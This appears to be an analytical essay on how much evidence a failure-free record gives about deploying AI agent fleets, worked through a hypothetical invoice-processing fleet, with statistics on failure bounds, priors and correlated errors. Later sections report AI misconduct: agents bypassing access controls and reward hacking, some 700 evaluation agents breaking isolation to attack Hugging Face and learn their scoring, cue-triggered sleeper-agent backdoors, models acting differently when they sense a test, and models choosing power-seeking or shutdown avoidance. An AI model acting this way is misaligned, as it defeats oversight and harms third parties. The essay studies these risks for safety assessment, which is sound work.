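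Even a clear result could arise because mistakes build on each other as a task goes on, or because longer tasks are harder for an agent than the time they take a human would suggest. Zhao argues that telling these apart requires testing one task at several lengths, perhaps with errors planted along the way. Sinha and colleagues, Serval, and Hou and colleagues have run controlled experiments since 2025 that either vary a task's length or score errors step by step. The invoice company could run a similar test by having the fleet reconcile a day, a week and a month of the same client's accounts, several times each.

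### What short tasks show about long ones

If the hazard is constant, the company can add up human-equivalent hours regardless of task length. The chance of completing 1,000 one-hour tasks without a failure is (2^(−1/T))^1,000. For 25 forty-hour tasks it is (2^(−40/T))^25. Both equal 2^(−1,000/T), so either clean record is equally good evidence about failures per hour. When there are many failures, the short tasks are more informative, because a failed forty-hour task doesn't show how many hours of work preceded the failure.

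If the hazard isn't constant, a long record of short tasks may be a poor guide. Suppose the company wants the fleet to close a client's books at the end of each quarter, which takes a clerk 40 hours. That is 200 times as long as an invoice. The fleet gets 2,499 invoices in 2,500 right, and if we treat closing the books as a longer version of the same work, its predicted success rate is:

- 98% with a falling hazard (κ = 0.7)
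- 92% with a constant hazard
- 32% with a rising hazard (κ = 1.5)

The fleet does about 403,000 human-equivalent hours of invoices in a fortnight, but every task is short, so those hours can't show which prediction is right. METR makes the same distinction when it says that 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The company would learn much more from 25 supervised closings. The fleet should complete about 23 of them with a constant hazard and about eight with the rising one. The closings would not reliably distinguish a constant hazard from a falling one, but that matters less for the decision.

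Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time they take humans rises from two to 30 minutes, then become steadily harder. An agent that handles its current tasks well is therefore more likely to succeed when moved from three-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to five-hour ones, although both increases are tenfold. If invoice work follows the same pattern, the fleet's record is a much better reason to move the fleet to 25-minute invoices than to let it close the books.

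### Misconduct over long runs

These curves describe failures of competence, in which an agent tries to do a task and can't. Misconduct, such as bypassing an access control, doesn't necessarily follow the same curves. An agent that stops at a locked system behaves well but fails its task, while one that breaks in may complete it. METR's reviewers check for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, but a company that logs only task completion could count the break-in as a success.

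The length of a run seems to matter for misconduct too. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused the model's internal use and rebuilt its safeguards. It concluded that safety tests should match the length of runs in real use, and that monitoring has to consider what a whole sequence of actions is working towards, as well as whether each action is allowed. This is a reason to test long runs for misconduct, but it gives no way to predict behaviour on longer jobs from hours of good behaviour on invoices.

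### How long people let Claude Code work

Most agent runs in everyday use are short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed each turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from when the agent started working to when it stopped. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes in October 2025. That threshold rose to over 45 minutes by January 2026, then fell slightly.

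The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work. Turn length measures running time, so it has the same weakness that running time has for the invoice fleet. The same amount of work can take a shorter turn if the model is more capable or if the agent splits the work among helper agents.

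Experienced users also supervised the agent differently. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving every step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, although people who distrusted the tool may have given up long before their 750th session, which would also raise the share of sessions without manual approval.

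Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

A programmer who stops approving each step can still watch the agent work and interrupt it. In a later study, Anthropic found that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, which gives them many chances to notice its habits. The invoice fleet's supervisor sees only a small fraction of the fleet's work. Once the fleet releases payments itself, the money may be gone before the supervisor opens the invoice.

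## Tasks and actions: how much a clean count proves

The invoice company could count the fleet's actions instead of hours. A standard statistical method turns a count without failures into an upper limit on the failure rate. The count's usefulness depends on how many of the invoices someone checked and how many more the company is about to let the fleet process.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose each invoice goes wrong with the same probability p, whatever happens to the others. The chance of n correct invoices in a row is (1 − p)^n. The company can then ask how large p could be and still produce a clean run 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

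p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Beyond a few dozen trials this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean invoices | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Clerk's time | Fleet's time | Failures a day the fleet could still have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% (1 in 17) | 1¼ days | 30 seconds | 8,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 75 days | 30 minutes | 144 |
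| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 30 years | 50 hours | 1.4 |

The 95% is a property of the test. A fleet whose true failure rate was exactly at the limit would still pass one such test in 20. A company that wants 99% confidence has to use 4.6/n. At 95% confidence, one failure raises the limit to 4.7/n and two raise it to 6.3/n. The clerk who got two invoices wrong in 5,000 has an observed error rate of one in 2,500, but the upper limit is about one in 800.

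The bound assumes that the trials are independent, which they may not be if thousands of invoices share one client's template. It also assumes that the model, its instructions and the mix of invoices stay the same, and that someone notices every failure.

Noticing failures is the hard part for a fleet. In the 50 minutes the fleet takes to process 5,000 invoices, the supervisor reads about 50. If the supervisor picks them at random and finds nothing wrong, the company has 50 clean trials and an upper limit of 5.8% on the failure rate. By the time the fleet has processed 300,000 invoices, the supervisor has checked 3,000, so even if all of them are clean, the company can claim only the limit in the middle row of the table.

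Waiting for complaints doesn't solve this. With the 60-day average detection lag used earlier, only 11% of the failures in a two-week trial surface by its last day. If nobody has complained about any of the 2,016,000 invoices by then, the limit on the failure rate is about one in 73,000, compared with one in 673,000 if failures surfaced immediately.

### Fifty clean actions

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon Web Services, describes a scheme based on action volume. Each agent gets a score from 0 to 100 for its latest 50 actions. Accuracy makes up a quarter of the score, and the rest comes from safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency. A new agent starts on probation and can only read and list. An agent in the top tier, from 91 to 100, has full access, and people audit its work only afterwards.

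An agent must keep its score above the promotion threshold for the whole window to move up. If one invoice counts as one action, a single copy of the invoice agent fills the window in 100 minutes. No rule sets a minimum time, so the copy could go from probation to full access in five hours, even if each of its three promotions required a new window.

An agent can complete 50 actions without an error and still have a failure rate near 6%. It may not need a clean window to enter the top tier, which requires a score of 96. If accuracy is the share of correct actions, an agent with perfect marks for everything else could get eight of its 50 actions wrong and still qualify.

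Luck matters a lot in a window this short. An agent that makes a serious mistake in one action out of 50 has a 36% chance of a clean window. If the company scored all 200 copies of such an agent separately, about 73 would have a clean window at any moment, even though they all run the same model.

A short window makes more sense for demotion, because a sudden run of errors would barely move an average taken over 50,000 actions. AWS demotes an agent immediately when its safety score drops below a floor or the system detects an injected instruction. The design also adds evidence beyond the count. It mixes in test cases with known right answers, which makes failures easier to notice. Whenever someone changes the agent's prompt, configuration or tools, it reruns a set of tests that includes simulated attacks, and it blocks the new version if the agent makes even one unauthorised tool call during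 those attacks.

Schachter's *Earned Autonomy* describes a home-made system with even lower thresholds, which keeps a separate tally for each kind of task a game studio's agents do. By its formulas, 12 clean approvals meet the thresholds for acting alone, though a further check on the stakes can still send an action to a person. After 12 clean trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is still 22%.

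The tally also counted failures as successes. Schachter found that agents were reaching full autonomy on drafts that users kept rewriting before approving. The system now measures how much of the text the user changed. An approval doesn't count if the user changed more than 40% of the draft, and it counts against the agent if the user changed more than 70%. The invoice company would need a similar measure if its staff corrected payments before releasing them.

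### Test miles in California

Regulators of self-driving cars have counted miles for years. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules adopted on 28 April. Under these rules, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment. Each phase requires 50,000 miles for a light vehicle and 500,000 for a heavy one. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle and the way the company operates it are safe.

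If a car drives its 50,000 miles without a crash, the zero-failure bound still allows a rate of one crash every 16,700 miles. American drivers have a reported crash about every 526,000 miles, so the car could crash about 30 times as often as they do and still pass. With 500,000 crash-free miles, it could still crash about three times as often. The mileage can expose a badly faulty vehicle, but most of the argument that a car is safe has to come from the safety case.

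The law firm Covington notes that the department also has wide discretion. It must be satisfied that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define. A manufacturer that makes any of seven specified changes, such as altering the days of operation, needs a modified permit and must meet further mileage requirements.

A mileage minimum depends on fleet size, just as the invoice count does. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drives over 4 million miles a week, or 50,000 miles about every two hours.

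The classic calculation of how many miles would be enough is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's distances for three claims about a self-driving fleet's fatality rate, at 95% confidence. They assumed 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. The last column applies Waymo's pace.

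| Claim about the fatality rate | Miles needed | 100 test cars | 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No higher than the human rate, after a test without deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years | 16 months |
| Within 20% of the estimate | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 42 years |
| 20% better than the human rate | 11.3 billion | 518 years | 54 years |

When the report came out, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, and at its current pace it would have passed 275 million about a week later. Driving 275 million miles supports the claim in the top row only if nobody died and the system stayed the same throughout. Waymo's operations have expanded, and developers of self-driving cars usually update their software.

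Waymo has much better evidence about harms that happen more often. Its figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or worse, where human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58. The 95% upper limit for three events is 7.8, which is still less than a seventh of the human figure.

Engineers knew about this problem long before self-driving cars. Strigini (2021) called the RAND result "not news" and pointed to a paper that Littlewood and Strigini had published in 1993. In aviation, the target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours or fewer, and demonstrating that would take three billion hours without one. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) explains that Western aviation authorities require high-quality development practices for software rather than a statistical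 demonstration, while Britain's nuclear regulator wants both good development and independent checks, including statistical tests. California's mix of miles and a safety case is closer to the nuclear approach.

The invoice company can test for rare failures more easily than a car maker can, because each trial takes only two minutes of computing. It needs 30 million clean invoices, or 208 days of the fleet's work, to show that a given serious failure happens less than once in 10 million invoices. It still needs a way to detect that failure every time it happens.

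### The volume to be unlocked

A limit on the failure rate doesn't account for how much work the agent will do next. The clerk and the fleet could each have a record of 5,000 clean invoices, but the clerk will process 40 tomorrow and the fleet 144,000.

To compare them, the company needs the chance that the next m invoices are all clean. Suppose that before the trial it considers every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n clean invoices, Bayes' theorem gives the rate p a probability density of (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, with most of the weight near zero. At any given p, the next m invoices are all clean with probability (1 − p)^m. Averaging over p gives

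∫₀¹ (1 − p)^m × (n + 1)(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

| Clean record (n) | Clerk's next day (m = 40) | Fleet's next day (m = 144,000) | Fleet's next fortnight (m = 2,016,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 99.2% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| 300,000 | 99.99% | 68% | 13% |
| 2,016,000 | over 99.99% | 93% | 50% |

With the same record that makes the clerk likely to have a clean day tomorrow, the fleet has about a 3% chance of one. For a 50% chance, the company needs a clean record covering as much work as it is about to allow. For 90% it needs nine times as much, and for 95% nineteen times. A clean day is too strict a standard for ordinary errors, of which the fleet makes 58 a day, but it may be the right one for a failure that the company can't tolerate even once.

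The company can also use the formula to start small. After 5,000 clean invoices, it could let the fleet release about 550 payments with a 90% chance that all of them go well. If they do, the record is longer and the next batch can be slightly bigger. Bishop and colleagues call this process confidence bootstrapping. They calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation that keeps the risk of a mishap below a chosen level. Safe operation extends the horizon, but a growing fleet uses it up faster, so in calendar time the horizon grows more slowly than for a fleet of fixed size.

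Unlocking invoices in small steps lets the company stop after the first failure, before the fleet has repeated it, but it doesn't make a clean run more likely. Under the uniform prior, unlocking another 2.7 million this way takes about 60 steps, each with a 90% chance of being clean, so the chance that all of them are clean is 0.9^60, or 0.2%. Unlocking the 2.7 million at once has the same chance.

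### What the company believed beforehand

That 3% owes a lot to the uniform prior, which is a strange description of what anyone believes about an invoice agent. It treats a failure rate above 50% as just as likely as one below it. Other priors give very different answers for the same 5,000 clean invoices and the same next day:

- The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. It gives 18%.
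- Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the fleet can never make this kind of failure, and spreads the other 50% evenly over all rates. It gets 99.98%.

The last figure is an artefact of spreading half the company's belief evenly across failure rates. Most of that half falls on high rates, which 5,000 clean invoices rule out, so nearly all the belief moves to "never fails". The company may have had a reason for the 50%, but it had no reason to spread the rest evenly.

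In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then uses the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic result, rather than one chosen for convenience. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues, 2011) presents an early version of the method.

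In the worst case for the invoice company, all of the other 50% is on a failure rate of about one in 36,000. A fleet with that rate has an 87% chance of processing 5,000 invoices without a failure, and then a 98% chance of failing at least once the next day. The company's confidence in a clean day drops from 99.98% to 54%.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to RAND's example of showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. It assumes the developers aimed for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and compares assessors with different levels of confidence that the developers succeeded.

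Expressed as odds, 95% confidence is 19 to 1. An assessor who starts out 90% confident has odds of 9 to 1, and reaching 19 to 1 means multiplying them by 2.1, which takes 69 million test miles without a death. An assessor who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million. A uniform prior gives almost exactly the classical answer of 275 million, which lies between the two.

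A company in a hurry could declare itself 90% confident without evidence. Zhao and colleagues want the figure to come from evidence, such as the record of similar systems or the verification of a simple safety mechanism that doesn't rely on machine learning. The invoice company could have its payment system refuse any transfer to a bank account that a person hasn't confirmed. Engineers can test a rule like that thoroughly, so it would justify far more confidence about misdirected payments than how careful the model seems. Under this method, no number of clean miles driven by the car can support a claim stricter than the goal that the prior belief was about.

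The same paper helps with the model upgrade that the calendar rule couldn't handle. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, those miles count in full and the new version needs none of its own. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed, because the assessor had a strong belief about the old design and now has only a weaker one, that the new design is probably no worse. An invoice company that changes models in week six could keep part of the record, but it would need good evidence that the new model is at least as safe.

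### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Every success adds equally to a clean count, even an invoice that the agent would have got wrong on a second attempt. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a safe answer 99 times and a harmful one the hundredth.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this randomness to forecast the risk of a large deployment from a small test. They estimate each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the bad behaviour. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so they take the ten highest in the test and convert each probability p to −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that the top values on this scale should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number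 of requests. They fit the line and extend it to the size of the deployment.

The test of the method used 100,000 generated requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The method forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be, using samples of 100 to 1,000. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000.

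Some forecasts missed by much more, so the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test requests. The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 requests would produce a particular harmful answer. Those forecasts, made from 1,000 test requests, were off by an average factor of about 20.

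Another experiment is closer to the problem of an agent with permissions. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for a model and gave it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one, the error was 0.14. A model may answer such questions differently from how it acts with real tools.

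The invoice company could run 1,000 test invoices 100 times each in a copy of its systems that can't move money. The fleet would finish in 17 hours. If one invoice led to a payment to the wrong account in eight of its 100 runs, a single run would have had a 92% chance of missing the problem. Going from 1,000 invoices to a day's 144,000 is also within the range the researchers tested, at most three orders of magnitude.

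The forecast holds only if future invoices resemble those in the test set. The researchers didn't study what happens when the two differ, and warn that attackers may adapt their requests to the model.

### What counts as one

Every calculation so far needs a value for n, and the company has some freedom in choosing it. Suppose a copy makes five tool calls per invoice to open the document, read it, find the purchase order, look up the supplier and prepare the payment. One wrong payment in 2,500 invoices is then one in 12,500 actions. If a developer changes the matching tool to handle one line of the invoice at a time, and the average invoice then takes 20 calls, the failure rate falls to one in 50,000 actions, even though one invoice in 2,500 is still paid wrongly.

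AWS's scheme counts tool calls, so its 50-action window would cover ten invoices before the change and two or three afterwards. A copy would process ten invoices and fill the window in 20 minutes. If all ten were clean, the upper limit on the failure rate per invoice would be 26%.

Easy work can pad the count even when the unit stays fixed. Suppose nine invoices in ten come from suppliers that the company has paid many times, and nearly all the risk comes from new suppliers. A record of 3,000 clean invoices then includes only 300 from new suppliers. The limit for new suppliers is 1%, ten times the figure for the whole record. If the trial included no new suppliers, the record sets no limit for them. Schachter's system halves the stakes for a type of action that has recurred at least three times with consistent approval. That is reasonable for the hundredth invoice from the same supplier,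 as long as those approvals don't also give the agent more freedom with unfamiliar suppliers.

Robotaxi companies' mileage totals raise similar questions. In December 2026 Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but it wasn't clear whether the total included miles with a human supervisor, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, according to state data reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. An empty car can still hit a pedestrian, so those miles count as evidence about that kind of harm, but they provide none about passengers opening doors into traffic.

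The right unit therefore depends on the type of failure. The company should count wrong payments per invoice, because each one is a failure of a whole task. It should count bypassed access controls per action, because a log of completed tasks can miss them. The company should choose these units before the trial begins, because afterwards anyone who wants the fleet promoted can pick whichever unit gives the lowest failure rate.

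## Contexts: why a million actions can be few observations

The zero-failure bound holds only if trials are independent, and invoices that share a template aren't. An agent that reads the template correctly a few times will probably read it correctly every time, so 5,000 such invoices may provide little more evidence than the first few.

A fleet of agents repeats itself in this way more than a team of clerks does, because its copies share the same weights and so tend to make the same mistakes. The same suppliers also keep sending the same kinds of invoice.

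### Copies that fail together

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, measured how much independent judgement several copies of a model provide. They had language models read transcripts of the opening rounds of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and work out which of two hint conventions each player was using, with three copies of a model reading each transcript. If the copies erred independently, all three would rarely be wrong about the same player.

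| Players the models had evidence about | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy wrong | 32% | 11% |
| All three copies wrong | 16% | 9% |
| All three wrong, if errors were independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| Independent observers that three copies are worth | 1.64 | 1.11 |

The better model makes fewer errors, but its copies share nearly all the errors that remain. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a player, three other copies all did the same 78% of the time. Letting it reason for much longer made no real difference. Much of the overlap came from players who were hard for any model to read, so mixing different Claude models helped only a little, raising the figure to 1.48.

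In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found an even closer link in a small open model. They ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. The handoff may explain some of this, since the second agent builds on the first one's work, but the link weakened when the second agent ran on a different model.

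So for the invoice company, it hardly matters which copy processed an invoice. Two hundred clean records of 10,080 invoices each amount to one record of 2,016,000. A copy is also a weak check on another copy's payments.

### Effective sample size

Survey researchers have long dealt with a similar problem. If they interview ten people in each village, neighbours tend to give similar answers, so 1,000 interviews tell them less than 1,000 people picked at random would. They correct for this by calculating an effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information:

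effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of actions, m is the number of actions per context and r is the correlation between actions in the same context. Each action counts as a separate observation if r is 0, but all the actions in a context count as a single observation if r is 1. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same formula to safety tests of AI models, where the prompts often come from a few templates.

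If the fleet's 2,016,000 invoices come evenly from 400 suppliers, and each supplier counts as a context, then m is 5,040. With r = 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 5,039 × 0.05, or about 253, so the fortnight's work is equivalent to about 8,000 independent observations. With r = 1, it is equivalent to 400.

Most of that information arrives very early.

| Time | Invoices | Invoices per supplier | Effective sample size (r = 0.05) |
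|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6,000 | 15 | 3,529 |
| 1 day | 144,000 | 360 | 7,599 |
| 14 days | 2,016,000 | 5,040 | 7,970 |
| 28 days | 4,032,000 | 10,080 | 7,985 |

As volume grows, the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds the number of suppliers divided by r, which is 8,000 here. The second fortnight adds two million invoices but only the equivalent of 15 observations. Two million invoices from 800 suppliers would have been equivalent to almost 16,000 observations.

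By this measure, the clerk's probation compares much better with the fleet's. If the clerk's 5,000 invoices came from the same 400 suppliers, each supplier sent only 12 or 13 of them, and the six-month probation was equivalent to about 3,200 observations. The fleet processed 403 times as many invoices in its fortnight but gained only about two and a half times as much information.

The supervisor, who can read only one invoice in a hundred, reads 20,160 in a fortnight, or about 50 per supplier. Those invoices are worth about 5,800 observations, so checking 1% of the work keeps nearly three-quarters of the information, as long as the supervisor spreads the checks across suppliers.

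### Arguing for a value of r

The company can't calculate r from a record with no failures. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines r as the share of all variation in outcomes that lies between contexts rather than within them. When no invoice has failed, there is no variation and the calculation becomes zero divided by zero, so someone has to argue for a value of r instead.

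Values from other tests of language models suggest that 0.05 may be too low. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared the margin of error on three common tests with and without allowing for related questions. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for them tripled the margin, which implies an r of about 0.54 under the formula. The same calculation gives about 0.09 for another reading test. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examined when models name individual people in their answers, measured an r of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt, so its 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. At that value, the fleet's fortnight of actions would be equivalent to about 1,550 independent ones.

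All of these figures come from frequent outcomes. The company could estimate r for its own everyday errors, of which the fleet makes about 800 in a fortnight, but serious failures might cluster more or less tightly than those errors do.

It helps to think about what r means when failures are rare. Suppose a small share q of suppliers cause trouble for the fleet, that the fleet gets their invoices wrong at a rate f, and that it never fails on anyone else's. The definition of r then gives

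r = f(1 − q) / (1 − qf)

which is very close to f when q is small. So r = 0.05 means that the fleet gets about one in 20 of a troublesome supplier's invoices wrong, and r = 1 means that it gets them all wrong. People who know the invoices can argue about that. A template that puts the bank details in an unusual place might cause an error every time, while a blurred scan might cause one only occasionally.

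A troublesome supplier with 5,040 invoices and an error rate of one in 20 would have produced about 250 failures. If the company saw none, it can be almost certain that none of its 400 suppliers is troublesome. It knows much less about the next supplier to sign up, because 400 clean suppliers are still consistent with up to 0.75% of suppliers in general being troublesome. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that the need for a clustering correction depends on how the sample was chosen, not just on correlation. The company can largely ignore the correction if the fleet will only ever pay these same 400 suppliers for the same kinds of work, but not if it expects new suppliers.

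The formula is also rough for rare events. Kaur calls putting an effective sample size into a failure-rate calculation a first-order heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each context has its own failure rate drawn from a smooth distribution. For the fleet's clean fortnight, the three approaches give very different 95% upper limits on the failure rate:

- Treating every invoice as independent gives one in 673,000.
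- The beta-binomial model with r = 0.05 gives about one in 14,000.
- The effective sample size with r = 0.05 gives about one in 2,700.

The last of these fits the case of a few troublesome suppliers with the same error rate. The beta-binomial limit is lower because that model also allows for suppliers with much smaller error rates, so a larger volume still provides some information, and doubling it lowers the limit by about 11%. The company doesn't know which pattern its failures follow, but either one makes the record at least 47 times weaker than it appears from the raw count.

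### Ways to count coverage

A company that can't settle on a value for r can still measure how many kinds of situation its record covers. In 1993 John Musa, a software engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described the operational profile, a list of everything a program's users do with it and how often they do each thing. Testers draw their cases in those proportions so that the failure rate in testing predicts the failure rate in use. The invoice company could list its invoice types and their frequencies, then compare the list with the invoices its supervisor has checked. But a sample drawn in proportion to use contains few examples of each rare type. A type that makes up one invoice in 10,000 would appear about twice in a fortnight's checks.

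Makers of self-driving cars define an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a car is meant to drive itself. For the fleet of agents, the domain might cover invoices in two currencies from suppliers already on file. Defining it limits what the company claims, since a record from inside the domain is no evidence of how the agents would handle an invoice from outside it. But the definition doesn't show how much of the domain the fleet has encountered.

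Neither method helps with kinds of invoice that nobody thought to list. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed an estimate for a similar problem while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. They estimated the chance that the next case is of a new kind as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of cases. If we shuffle the record, the chance that the last case is of a kind not seen earlier equals the share of cases that are the only one of their kind. The next case should be about as likely to be new.

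Suppose 200 of the roughly 20,000 invoices that the supervisor checked were each the only one of its kind among those checked. Then about 1% of the next invoices will be of an unchecked kind, or 1,440 a day for the fleet. The company could send those to a person even after it promotes the fleet. At a minute each, reviewing them would take 24 hours of work a day at first, and fewer would arrive as more kinds became familiar.

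The estimate assumes that future invoices come from the same source as past ones, so it fails when the company takes on a client in a new industry.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) shows how many failures an easy mix of cases can hide. It tested agents running on 16 models in simulated worlds, each with a hazard-free version and versions that contained a hazard. Agents followed planted instructions in 11.1% of the runs that contained them and mishandled technical faults in 49.7% of the runs that contained those. Both rates were zero in the hazard-free worlds, largely because there were no planted instructions to follow. Similarly, a fleet of invoice-processing agents that meets no forged invoices during its probation will have no failures on forgeries in its record.

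### Drawing the boundaries

All of these measures depend on what the company counts as one context. If it splits each supplier's invoices into ten types and keeps r at 0.05, it has 4,000 contexts, and the same fortnight's invoices seem to be worth 77,000 observations. But if a supplier's template causes the fleet to make errors on all ten types, the split adds no independent observations.

Dividing the record by supplier may also be too fine. If each of the 400 suppliers produces its invoices with one of 12 accounting packages, and the fleet's mistakes depend on the package, there are only 12 contexts. With r = 0.05, the record is worth 240 observations. The standard corrections also become unreliable with so few groups. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum, and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a statistical test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8%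 to 12% of the time.

It makes sense to divide contexts by the cause of failure, which can be hard to see from the failures themselves. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined 34 partly correct solutions to one programming problem and found 16 different patterns of failed tests. Most came from the same mistake, which was relying on general rules of thumb when the problem required reasoning about the structure of the input. Counting the patterns would therefore overstate the number of separate causes.

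Dividing the contexts more finely makes the record look stronger, so the people who want the fleet promoted shouldn't choose the divisions. The company should settle them before the trial begins, as it should the exposure unit. Clerks who have handled the invoices will know which suppliers are alike. Since nobody can be sure which division is right, I think the company should calculate how much the record is worth as evidence by supplier, by accounting package and by client, and rely on the lowest figure it can't rule out.

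### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a clear recent case of clustered failure. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the evaluation, and they were looking for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation scored their work.

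These 700 lapses were far from independent. Most of the activity came from one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. The agents had the same kind of task and exchanged ideas and methods. Of the 533 agents that had been on the shared message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Many of them were already trying to cheat, so they weren't a random sample, but agents deciding independently would be unlikely to turn to the same target within hours.

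The failure rate depends heavily on the context. It is over 90% among those 533 agents, 58% among the 1,200 and at most a few per cent among all the agents OpenAI launched. A company that had watched the same model do ordinary tasks might have recorded a rate close to zero.

Communication can turn separate contexts into one. Beaumaster and Schrater found that human forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 15% more often than forecasters on different teams. Forecasters who had received the same training made no more shared errors than those with different training. If the invoice company lets its copies share notes about difficult suppliers, one bad note could affect every supplier it mentions, so the company should count those suppliers as one context.

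### Behaviour that depends on a cue

An agent's behaviour can depend on context that has nothing to do with its work. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recounts how, in 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agent" models that behaved helpfully in evaluations but turned harmful in response to an ordinary-looking cue, such as the current year in their instructions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that the harmful behaviour survived several kinds of safety training. It also finds that models can pick up similar triggers by accident from their training data.

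If a fault depends on the year, the fleet's two million invoices from one fortnight count as a single observation, because they all share the same year. The company could vary the date in a test environment, but it can't try every cue that might trigger a fault.

An agent may take probation itself as a cue that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models, and in every model the classifiers distinguished test prompts from real-use prompts better than chance. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model trained to produce a particular marker when it judged that it was in a test. Telling the model in its instructions that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that the scenario was a real deployment had a much weaker effect,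 perhaps because developers can also evaluate a deployed model.

Researchers deliberately trained that model to react to tests. Evidence about models without such training is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say it suspected a test, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. In the paper's own tests, models very rarely mentioned being tested, though they may have noticed without saying so.

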